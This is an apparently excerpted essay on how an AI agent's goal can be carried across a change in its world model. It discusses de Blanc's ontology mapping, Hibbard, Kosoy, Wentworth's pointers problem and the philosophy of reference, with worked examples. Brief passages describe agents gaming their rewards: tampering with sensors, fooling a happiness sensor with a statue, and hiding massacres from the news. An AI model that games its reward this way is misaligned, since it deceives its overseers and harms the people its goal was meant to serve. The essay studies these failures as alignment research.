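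Armstrong's map $q$ runs in the same direction as $\phi$, but $q$ is given as part of the refinement, whereas de Blanc has to find $\phi$. He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, $\phi$ should match each state to its equivalent.

He therefore looks for a map that lets each model simulate the other. This requires a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse. An action's result in the new model can then be predicted by translating the current state into the old model, using the old model to predict what happens, and translating the answer back. The matrix for these three steps, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, should be close to the new model's matrix, $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated models should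 also predict the right sensor readings.

De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Think of $P$ as how often things really happen and $Q$ as a forecast. The divergence is the average penalty for relying on the forecast. It is zero for a perfect forecast and infinite for one that rules out something that can happen. If one outcome is certain, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave that outcome. De Blanc treats each model's own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as forecasts, adds up the divergences over all columns, and minimises

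$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1\|A_0\phi) + D(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows its verbal explanation.)

In a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc chose this measure, which gives a different result if you swap $P$ and $Q$. The paper doesn't explain the choice.

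### Four cells become five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A move to the left has these results:

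| Starting cell | Destination in the old model | Destination in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Cell 1 | Cell 1 |
| Cell 2 | Cell 1 | Cell 1 |
| Cell 3 | Cell 2 | Cell 2 |
| Cell 4 | Cell 3 | Cell 3 |
| Cell 5 | (no such cell) | Cell 4 |

In the matrices $T_0^L$ and $T_1^L$, each column is a starting cell and each row is a destination. The third column of $T_1^L$, for instance, has a 1 in the second row and 0 everywhere else, because a left move from cell 3 leads to cell 2.

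De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. It reached several local optima, maps that no small change improves but that aren't necessarily the best. In the best result of ten runs, $\phi$ translates the new cells into old ones as follows:

| $\phi$ | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
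| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second map, $\phi^{-1}$, translates the old cells into new ones:

| $\phi^{-1}$ | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
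| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

$\phi$ maps the two new ends to the old ends, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. It splits new cell 3 almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3.

The sensor readings determine how the end cells map, because mapping the new right end to an old middle cell would predict the wrong reading there. The three new inner cells all give the same reading, so the agent can distinguish them only by moving. New cell 2 is next to the left end, as old cell 2 was, and new cell 4 is next to the right end, as old cell 3 was. But new cell 3 isn't next to either end, and the old corridor had no cell like that.

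A left move from new cell 3 shows how this affects the predictions. The move actually leads to new cell 2. Translation puts the agent in old cell 2 or 3 with roughly equal probability, and the old model moves it to old cell 1 or 2. Translating back gives probabilities of 0.51 for new cell 1, 0.355 for cell 2 and 0.134 for cell 3. The true destination gets only 0.355, which adds $-\ln 0.355$, or about 1.04, to the total divergence. If $\phi$ sent cell 3 entirely to old cell 3, this forecast would improve, but the forecast for a right move would put the agent at the far end instead of in cell 4.

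De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the new middle cell comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time and as one of its neighbours about 71% of the time.

The original goal's old utilities are $(0,0,0,1)$, and the translated ones are $(0,0,0,0,1)$. The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less plausible alternative, that the agent might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected. That would suit designers who wanted the agent three steps from the left end.

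If the goal had instead been the second cell, the old utilities would be $(0,1,0,0)$, and the method would give $(0,1,0.503,0,0)$. In the four-cell corridor, the second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, but no cell in the five-cell corridor satisfies both conditions.

| What fixes the reward | New cell 2 | New cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the left end | 1 | 0 |
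| Two steps from the right end | 0 | 1 |
| De Blanc's map | 1 | 0.503 |

If nothing the designers said, meant or decided favours either description, the true reward is undefined in both cells. The value 0.503 cannot be the probability that cell 3 is really old cell 2, because old cell 2 does not exist. The method still produces a definite number, and an agent that follows it will go to cell 2. That would be a mistake if the designers had wanted the agent two steps from a door at the right-hand end.

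$U$ doesn't appear in the quantity that de Blanc minimises, so the method produces the same map whatever the designers wanted. *Extension & Universality* (2015) suggests a test that does use the goal. It would accept a new ontology only if, projected onto the old one, it leaves the same choices optimal. In its example, a statistical model's goal is to minimise the sum of squared errors, and adding a variable is an improvement if it makes the errors smaller. But every version of that model has predictions and data to compare, so the goal never loses its terms. To apply the test in the corridor, someone would first have to decide which new cell projects onto the old second one.

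De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and computationally impractical for large ontologies. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes and changes to the agent's sensors or motors, so the method isn't ready for his own example of temperature. A reader in the forum discussion thought the search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing and upgrading ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc hoped mainly to get other people working on the subject.

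### Searching the new model for a match

Another approach is to keep the goal as a description, which a program could use to search each new model for something that fits. Arbital suggests describing carbon by its structure, as something that contains six each of three kinds of smaller things and bonds to four others of its own kind in a tetrahedron.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) develops a version of this idea. Hibbard wanted to stop agents from deceiving their own sensors, so he defined utility on what the agent believes about the world rather than what it observes. The agent first learns a model, then finds structures in it that match the utility function's specifications, which might be text descriptions or pictures.

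His simplest example is a world with three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent has one sensor for $s$ and another for $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, but 1% of the time it is reversed. The sensors usually run through a cycle of seven steps, which is too long for two true-or-false variables, so the agent infers a third. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the variable that neither sensor shows. In the learned model, $r$ fits this description. The agent could overwrite its sensor readings, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would then lose track of $r$.

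Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. If it matches nothing, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match turns up. He expects designers to know enough about the world to avoid this, and to write specifications flexible enough for whatever model the agent learns. But the makers of the diamond machine also thought they knew what carbon was, and their specification, an indivisible object of type 6, matches nothing in nuclear physics. A looser description, such as something that bonds to four of its own kind in a tetrahedron, also matches silicon.

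Even in Hibbard's small world, the match depends on how the model stores its information. Suppose a model replaced $r$ with a variable $n$ that is true whenever $r$ is false and false whenever $r$ is true. With a few other changes to its rules, the model would make the same predictions about the sensors. But the unobserved variable would be $n$, so the same description would reward the opposite action at every step. Hibbard's agent avoids this only because it prefers the shortest model, and the extra negations make the alternative longer.

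### Rewards on predicted futures

Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, proposes a type of reward that doesn't depend on how a model stores its information. The reward is defined on instrumental states, Kosoy's term for the probabilities of all future observations, for every way the agent might act. States in two different models are the same instrumental state if they give the same probabilities, so it makes no difference whether Hibbard's agent tracks $r$ or $n$. A designer could describe $r$ as whatever the second sensor will show at the next step if the agent leaves it alone, without naming any hidden variable. Any model that predicts the agent's observations gives these rewards a value.

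This differs from a reward on sensor readings, because the agent can value something it isn't currently observing. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can look inside by opening a shutter, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin the paperclips. The agent should therefore keep the shutter closed most of the time, even though it then can't see the paperclips it is rewarded for making. Kosoy proves that for every reward of this type, there is an experiment whose result gives, on average, the correct reward for the state in which the experiment began.

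Such a reward can't distinguish between situations that no experiment by the agent could tell apart. Sometimes that is sensible, but designers may care about outcomes their agent will never be able to check. Kosoy's example is a robot bodyguard that could save someone's life by stepping in front of a bullet. If the robot's destruction ends its observations, the person surviving and the person dying afterwards are the same instrumental state and must get the same reward. Kosoy suggests that an external adviser might help here, but leaves the details to later work.

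The proposal also doesn't say how to carry over a reward that designers have already stated in one ontology. The agent could walk from the right end to the left end in three steps in the old corridor but needs four in the new one, so even the two right ends are different instrumental states. The designers' reward covered four instrumental states, none of which occurs in the new corridor. "One step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end" are both acceptable ways to extend that reward, because the agent can test either by walking.

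Kosoy considers choosing the extension that is smallest in a mathematical sense, but notes that there is usually more than one. Kosoy also leaves for later the option of choosing the extension with the shortest description. Kosoy doesn't expect de Blanc's map to solve the problem either. If the agent can't distinguish an instrumental state from a coin toss between two others, that state's reward must be the average of theirs, and Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's translated rewards should satisfy this condition.

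### An agent that keeps its first ontology

All these methods assume that the agent replaces its model. In 2011, a reader replying to a post by Armstrong on the forum LessWrong objected that a standard theoretical agent never does. Such an agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every hypothesis it can consider, and a utility function stated in the same terms. Evidence can make a hypothesis more or less likely but can't add a new one. The agent will either become increasingly confused or find an explanation in its original terms. Its utility function still applies in both cases, so the agent never has to translate it.

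The objection is correct about the agent, and Arbital's article describes a consequence using a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of its observations. The variant, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms and maximises the amount of diamond in them. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. AIXI-atomic then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do in our universe, but there is little reason to expect it to make diamonds here.

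The five-cell corridor gives a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose an agent can believe only in four-cell corridors, but can add hidden complications. It might decide that either cell 2 or cell 3 is sticky and takes an extra step to cross. These two explanations are mirror images and predict the same observations. If the goal is cell 2, the real middle cell has value 1 under one explanation and 0 under the other. An agent that finds them equally likely will value it at 0.5, almost exactly what de Blanc's map gives. The agent treats this as ordinary uncertainty, although no observation can resolve it.

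The reader who raised the objection conceded that a utility function written by people might no longer correspond to reality as they intended. A fixed prior guarantees that the agent's utility function always has a value, but the true reward is what the designers meant, and their ontology was wrong too. When they learn about neutrons, they will have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, no matter how they built the agent.

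Arbital's article warns that even an agent built to ask its programmers about doubtful cases might lose track of them if it defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms. A commenter objected that the whole problem comes from the toy example, because writing a goal directly into a hand-built ontology is an obvious dead end anyway. The commenter argued that a system that had learned what a programmer is from its perceptions could repeat that process under a new physical theory.

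This reply works for ordinary cases. A system that learned about diamonds from examples would probably still recognise them after learning nuclear physics. But its examples would come from people who had never considered isotopes, so relearning from those examples wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, unless those people's use of the word "carbon" already settled it.

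## Whether a concept already settles cases nobody foresaw

The makers of the diamond machine had never heard of neutrons, but their word "carbon" may already have either included or excluded carbon-14. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can have a definite extension (the set of things or situations it applies to) even if nobody who uses the word could work out what that extension is. If this is true of the words in a reward, the true reward stays well defined through an ontology shift, and a better world model helps people discover what it was all along.

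### Water before chemistry

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, is made of another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and people on both would have described "water" in the same way. According to Putnam, the word still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. On this view, a visitor from Earth who called the Twin Earth sea "water" in 1750 would have been wrong.

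Philosophers call this view externalism, because it holds that things outside speakers' heads help determine what their words refer to. People apply a word to samples around them and intend it to cover anything with the same underlying nature. They also rely on experts. *Does 'Rabbit' Refer to Rabbits?* (Liston, 2005) explains that, on this theory, someone who can't reliably recognise gold can still refer to it, because they belong to a community whose experts can recognise it and whose word "gold" is causally connected to gold. The theory explains scientific progress well. Chemists who thought water was an element had a false belief about H₂O, so later chemists could correct them without changing what "water" referred to.

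For "diamond", externalism settles some cases. The stone lodged in the rock is carbon with the right crystal structure, so it was a diamond all along. The dust is diamond too, but the gridworld reward counts diamonds, and chemistry doesn't determine how many diamonds a heap of dust contains. Rocks have no single underlying nature, since they can consist of many different minerals. It would be sensible to count the stone as one diamond and the material around it as one rock, but that doesn't follow from the nature of diamond.

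Carbon-14 raises another difficulty, because any sample belongs to several kinds at once. Liston describes a variation on Twin Earth in which all natural gold is the isotope gold-195, whereas on Earth it is gold-197. Ordinary speakers and scientists on the two planets talk and act exactly alike. Liston takes "gold" to refer to a different isotope on each planet, and concludes that the experts' practices can't determine its reference. That leaves only the connection between the word and the local samples to fix what the word refers to. But Earth's samples are instances of the element as well as the isotope, so "gold" could equally refer to the element and have the same extension on both planets.

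The makers' own samples rule out "six protons and six neutrons", because about 1% of the carbon in real diamonds is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. "Six protons" and "stable carbon" both fit the samples, but only the first includes carbon-14, which is radioactive, so a diamond made of it would slowly turn into nitrogen. An externalist could reply that the makers would have deferred to chemists, who classify elements by their number of protons. That is plausible if the makers wanted diamond as chemists understand it, but less so if they wanted jewels that last.

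### Discovery or decision

History provides a test of whether people discover the extensions of their words. LaPorte argues in *Natural kinds and conceptual change* that "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in the language of earlier speakers, and that scientists made it true by refining the words rather than discovering that it had been true all along.

Chinese speakers had long used their word for jade for the mineral nephrite when they came across jadeite, which looks similar but has a different structure. Metapsychology's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a review of LaPorte's book, compares them to visitors to Twin Earth. If Putnam were right, they should have refused to call jadeite jade, but after some debate they extended the word to cover both minerals. "Topaz" originally meant a yellow stone, and people later applied it to blue stones of the same mineral, but "ruby" still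 means only the red form of its mineral, and the blue form is called sapphire. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, another review of the book, says that no consistent policy determines these changes.

An externalist can answer that extending "jade" changed its meaning, in which case the later usage doesn't show that the original extension was open. The history alone doesn't settle which description is right, and Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, also finds LaPorte's account of jade unsatisfactory. Experiments on how people use the names of biological kinds have had mixed results. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) concludes that no single theory of reference fits all natural kind terms, and allows that in some cases there may be no fact about what a term refers to. So even if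 Putnam is right about "water", some scientific-sounding words in a reward may work differently.

### Words without a hidden nature

Designers often care about things less like water, such as happy users, honest answers or completed tasks. "Task completed" is probably the hardest for an externalist. A washed floor, a filed tax return and a repaired engine have no common structure for scientists to discover. Each meets a standard that somebody set, and the standard may not cover an unusual case. Experts sometimes help, as when a surveyor certifies that a building is complete, but the surveyor applies a rule that people wrote and may have to extend it.

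"Honest" combines several things that usually go together, such as saying what you believe and not trying to mislead anyone. But someone can mislead by saying only true things they believe, and someone who has deceived themselves can sincerely say something false. It isn't obvious that one underlying state explains all the ordinary examples of honesty and settles the unusual ones.

"Happy" might settle unforeseen cases better, because it may refer to a state of mind that scientists could investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this sense from a second, in which happiness is a life that goes well for the person living it. The second sense depends on what is good for people, so discoveries about the brain alone could not settle whether someone is happy in that sense.

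The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser idea of a natural kind, as a cluster of properties that some causal mechanism keeps together. This may suit happiness, since good mood, energy and satisfaction tend to reinforce each other. The externalist then has an answer for most people on most days, but no clear answer once the mechanism fails and the properties no longer occur together, which is also when a reward is likely to splinter.

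### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann described such failures in 1945, well before Putnam and Kripke. As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain his idea in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the predicate's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the predicate applies.

In Waismann's example, you find a cat in the next room, and it later grows gigantic or comes back to life after dying. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. He makes the same point about a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation.

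Waismann distinguishes open texture from vagueness. You can make a vague word like "tall" more precise by choosing a minimum height, but you can't remove open texture this way, because you can't write rules for surprises you can't foresee. Shapiro and Roberts also use Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother". For a long time, the woman who produced the egg was also the one who carried the child, and usually the one who raised it. Once three different people can fill these roles, the word no longer determines which of them is the real mother. In this and some other examples, as with rubes and bleggs, people had used a word on the assumption that certain features always go together.

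Waismann thought that most empirical concepts have open texture. Shapiro and Roberts agree that very few expressions, perhaps only those of rigorous mathematics, have a settled extension in every possible situation. But they point out that communication requires a word to be clear only in the situations where people actually use it. So people may rarely encounter an undecided case, even though almost every word has possible ones. This is less reassuring for a reward than for a conversation, because a capable agent may create situations that would otherwise never arise.

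An externalist would say that we simply don't know whether Waismann's strange gold is gold, and that future scientists will find out. Shapiro and Roberts reply that this works only in worlds divided into kinds much as ours is, and that classification also depends on people's purposes. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. His cat example does mix them. You can't be certain today that the animal won't grow enormous tomorrow, but that is a limit on what you know. The question about meaning is whether "cat" would still apply if it did.

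### Honour and happiness

Armstrong makes a similar argument about moral concepts. He imagines that Homer programmed an AI to increase people's honour. Honour has since splintered into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance, the right to precedence and much else, though many people in honour cultures would have felt it was a single, well-defined thing. Armstrong asks what advice would have helped Homer extend the concept well. He rules out telling Homer to use modern concepts instead, because he expects those to splinter too. He thinks gender is already splintering, since you can infer much less about someone's life from their gender than you could in Victorian England.

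Armstrong expects happiness to go the same way. A happy person today probably has friends, good health, interesting thoughts and some freedom of action. They also have continuous experience, a sense of identity and a carbon-based body. Armstrong is confident that the carbon is inessential, but he says there is no answer to whether a being without continuous experience or a sense of identity could be happy. People will have to choose whether to attach these features to "happiness" or to some other concept. He still thinks some answers are clearly better than others. For example, statues of happy people and written stories about them shouldn't count as happy.

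On his view, the gap between observed and true reward can have a definite value in one strange case and be undefined in another. Suppose an AI gets an observed reward of 1 for each happy person its sensor detects. If it makes a smiling statue that fools the sensor, the true reward is 0, so the gap is 1. If it creates a being that feels pleasure but starts afresh every second with no memory or identity, the gap is undefined.

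Armstrong mostly asserts this conclusion rather than arguing for it. Someone who thinks of happiness as a pleasant state of mind could say that the being is obviously happy at each moment, while someone who thinks of it as a good life could say that the being has no life to go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes these two senses, and designers who simply asked for happy people may never have chosen between them. If they didn't, Armstrong is right that a choice remains.

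### Newton's mass

Newton's word "mass" turned out to have two good candidates for its meaning. In his physics, momentum is mass times velocity, and a body's mass is the same for every observer. No quantity in Einstein's physics satisfies both principles. Relativistic mass, which increases with a body's speed, satisfies the first, and rest mass satisfies the second. Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing determines which quantity Newtonians were talking about. On his view, their word "mass" partially denoted both, so a sentence they wrote about mass is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither.

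Suppose a Newtonian designer rewards a machine with one point per kilogram of a body's mass. The body has a rest mass of 1 kg and travels at 60% of the speed of light, so its relativistic mass is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.6^2}} = 1.25 \text{ kg}.$$

If the observed reward is 1.25, the gap is 0.25 on one reading and 0 on the other, so it's neither true nor false that the observed reward is too high. If the observed reward is 2, the gap is 1 or 0.75, so the observed reward is definitely too high, although nothing determines by how much.

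Undecided cases are rare in everyday life. For a car at 100 km/h, the two masses differ by only a few parts in a thousand trillion. Field's account also suits the second cell of de Blanc's corridor, where two new cells each kept part of the old description. It helps less with a case like Waismann's cat, because it requires definite candidates for what the word denotes.

In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, Thomas Kuhn sees a sharper break, arguing that Einstein's mass is a different thing from Newton's because Newtonian mass is conserved while Einstein's can be converted into energy. If he is right, the term in the designer's reward no longer refers to anything. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, is more optimistic. He accepts that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help define its terms, but argues that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate.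 If one quantity satisfies all the assumptions, it doesn't matter which of them define the word, but "mass" is a problem because no quantity satisfies all the assumptions about it.

### Rabbits and hares

Sometimes the way people first encounter something determines what they call it. The philosopher Mark Wilson imagined isolated Druids who see an aeroplane in flight and call it a bird. If they had first found it on the ground in the forest, they would have called it a house. Either way, they would feel they were using the word as they always had.

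Liston applies this idea to the English colonists who arrived in America around 1620 and called the local hares "rabbits". (Liston simplifies the zoology, since America's common cottontails are rabbits, but the argument needs only some animals that could have gone either way.) There are three possible accounts of what the colonists meant:

- If "rabbit" meant only rabbits, most of what they said about American "rabbits" was false.
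- If it came to mean hares, they were comparing hares with hares when they said that the local rabbits tasted worse than the ones in England.
- If it had always meant rabbits in the Old World and hares in the New, everything comes out true, but they were somehow prepared for animals they had never imagined.

Liston finds none of these convincing and thinks the colonists simply noticed a resemblance and used a convenient word. In England, hunters sent trained ferrets into burrows to drive out rabbits. If the colonists had tried this in America, they would have found that the local animals didn't burrow, and might well have called them hares. Liston concludes that even someone who knew everything about the colonists' concepts and how they had used the words in England couldn't have predicted which word they would use.

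Americans still call some hares jackrabbits, and few people would say that they are misusing English, although an externalist could insist that the colonists made a mistake that zoologists later corrected. The colonists resemble Armstrong's agent, whose reward became a count of red objects only because it encountered red eggs before it had a feature for shape.

Milkov's *Wandering Significance* (2010) summarises Wilson's view, from his book of the same name, that philosophers have been too optimistic about people's ability to form concepts with sharp, objectively assessable boundaries. Neither Wilson's example of the Druids nor Liston's example of the colonists gives us a way to count the undecided cases in advance. Even if a word works perfectly well in familiar surroundings, that is little evidence that its extension is settled elsewhere.

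### The rule-following sceptic

All these accounts leave ordinary cases settled, but the sceptic in Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein denies even this. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant "quus", a rule that gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. On that rule, your answer should have been 5.

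All your past answers fit both rules. Kripke's sceptic argues that even if you were always disposed to answer 125, that doesn't settle which rule you meant, because your dispositions cover only finitely many numbers and include a disposition to make mistakes. If you say that you meant counting two groups of things together, the sceptic asks the same question about "counting". The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what you meant, so more evidence couldn't help, whereas Goodman's grue problem was about which prediction the evidence supports.

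If the sceptic is right, nothing determines how a word applies to any new case, not even whether the designers' word "diamond" applies to an ordinary diamond that turns up tomorrow. The same problem arises for a reward programmed into a simulator. Kripke points out that machines can malfunction, so what a machine is supposed to compute depends on what its designer meant. The argument therefore applies equally to every reward and gives no special reason to worry about ontology shifts.

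There are several ways to resist this scepticism. Kripke discusses the possibility that a community's agreement gives its members standards for correcting one another, even though no fact about an individual determines what they mean. David Lewis suggested that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural ones unless the way we use the words prevents it. His suggestion, which resembles Armstrong's restriction to natural refactorings, rules out "quus" but may not decide between carbon and stable carbon, which are both reasonably natural. Liston claims only that we have no reason to be confident that facts about meaning exist, whereas the sceptic denies that they do. Shapiro and Roberts think that open texture leads to general scepticism about meaning only if you insist that meaning and the facts must settle every possible case.

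### Reflection and moral facts

When the use of a word leaves a case open, the designers' judgement might still settle it. The true reward could be whatever they would conclude it is if they knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully, rather than whatever they actually decide later. If everyone who built the diamond machine would conclude on reflection that only appearance matters, then a carbon-14 diamond counts.

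The colonists show why reflection may not always settle a case. People's conclusions can depend on which examples they consider first, and designers who think carefully may still disagree. Reflection settles a case if every reasonable way of thinking it through leads to the same answer. That is probably true of the statues of happy people, but much less clearly true of the being that starts afresh every second.

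A moral fact might settle that case even if reflection doesn't. Perhaps the being's pleasure is valuable, whether or not anyone would ever realise it. This would determine the true reward only if the designers meant the reward to follow the moral facts. Someone who asked an agent to do what is really good for people may have meant this, but someone who asked it to win a boat race or complete a tax return didn't. The moral facts could also make the being's pleasure valuable without making the word "happy" apply to the being.

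Armstrong tries to avoid the dispute over moral facts. Moral realists hope to discover the right system of morality and their opponents hope to construct one, but he observes that nobody can yet write down either system for an AI to follow. This is a good practical reason to work on how concepts change, though it doesn't show that the true reward is undefined rather than just unknown.

### What each account implies for the gap

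Whether the gap is determinate in a situation nobody foresaw depends on how the words in the reward work.

| Account | Gap in ordinary cases | Gap in unforeseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism, for words with one hidden nature | Determinate | Determinate, but perhaps unknown |
| Open texture | Determinate | Undefined where use and the facts leave the word open |
| Partial denotation | Determinate, or very nearly | Determinate only where all candidates give the same true reward |
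| Wilson and Liston | Determinate for practical purposes | No reason to assume that it's determinate |
| Rule-following sceptic | Never determinate | Never determinate |
| Designers' reflection | Determinate | Determinate where reasonable reflection converges |
| Moral facts | Determinate if the designers meant to follow them | Determinate if the facts cover the case, but perhaps unknown |

Different accounts can be right about different words in the same reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each diamond delivered to a happy customer. "Diamond" may have a hidden nature that settles nearly every case, while "happy" has open texture. If the customer is the being without continuous experience, the true reward for delivering a real diamond is undefined. But if the agent delivers glass, the true reward is 0 whether or not the customer counts as happy, so an observed reward of 1 is too high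 by 1.

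## Whether different world models share enough concepts to translate a reward

Even if it is settled who counts as "happy", an agent can act on the word only if something in its own world model corresponds to happiness. That model may have developed separately from the designers' picture of the world. Some researchers hope that any good model of the same world will end up with many of the same concepts, which would make a reward fairly easy to translate from one model to another.

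### The pointers problem

People care about things they can't observe. You want a friend to be well, not just to look well when you meet. Statisticians call a variable latent if you have to infer it from observations. The alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that nearly everything people value is latent. You infer trees, cars and other people's feelings from the light that reaches your eyes.

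Wentworth represents a person as an agent with a world model $M$ who chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$\mathbb{E}_M[\,u(Z) \mid a\,],$$

where $Z$ stands for the latent variables the person cares about. The person can only ever work with an estimate of $Z$, but what they value is $Z$ itself. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

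To help this person, an AI has to identify $Z$, but its own model may contain no such variable. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. To the person, "ghost" seems to point at something in the world, just as "tree" does. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

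If the AI plans with the person's model, its predictions will be poor wherever that model is wrong, but if it plans with its own, the utility function may have nothing to apply to.

This affects the gap between observed and true reward. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person gives low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to prefer massacres that stay out of the news. We can say the observed reward is then far too high because massacres are real whether or not anyone photographs them. With ghosts, whether the gap is defined depends on how the reward is worded. Suppose there are no ghosts. If the true reward is the number of happy ghosts, it is 0, and a convincing séance that earns an observed reward of 1 produces a gap of 1. If the true reward is the average happiness of all ghosts, both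 it and the gap are undefined.

Wentworth doesn't think most concepts are like "ghost". Trees, for example, recur all over the Earth, and examining one tells you a good deal about the others. He expects even an alien with a very different world model to notice this pattern.

### Preferences without complete worlds

Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that a utility function must assign a number to every complete physical state of the universe. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that rational preferences don't require this. He uses Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which preferences apply directly to events, such as "my friend recovers".

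Events can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Each has a probability $P$ and a desirability $V$, and the desirabilities have to average correctly. If $A$ and $B$ can't both happen,

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose a full recovery has probability 0.6 and desirability 10, and a partial recovery has probability 0.2 and desirability 5. The desirability of "my friend recovers" is then $(6 + 1)/0.8 = 8.75$. This calculation doesn't require a molecule-by-molecule description of the recovery. A complete world would be an event so specific that no further detail could be added, and the framework doesn't require such events to exist.

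On this view, designers can have coherent preferences about diamonds without a rule that translates every possible arrangement of particles into their own terms. Tables and diamonds have the same standing as quarks, since an agent infers all of them from experience.

It doesn't help much when someone redescribes the events. Suppose the makers of the diamond machine give "the machine makes a diamond" a desirability of 1, and then learn that one in a thousand of the diamonds it might make would consist of carbon-14. The averaging rule requires only that

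$$1 = 0.999\,V(\text{stable carbon}) + 0.001\,V(\text{carbon-14}).$$

| Desirability of a carbon-14 diamond | Desirability of a stable one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.001 |
| −10 | 1.011 |

Every row is coherent. The choice between them hardly affects the value of stable diamonds, but it matters a lot once the machine can choose which kind to make. If the new model replaces the old one, so that "contains a type-6 object" is no longer an event, there is no equation to satisfy.

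A reviewer makes a similar complaint below Demski's post. They agree that the ontology problem is real but think the framework only hints at a solution, because Demski doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions or how the agent should revise their desirabilities as it learns.

### Natural latents

The most developed positive answer is a theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem uses two conditions on a latent variable $\Lambda$ to establish when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

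**Mediation** means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that once you know $\Lambda$, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

**Redundancy** means that you could work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, knowing exactly how the molecules in one corner are moving barely helps you predict how those in another are moving.

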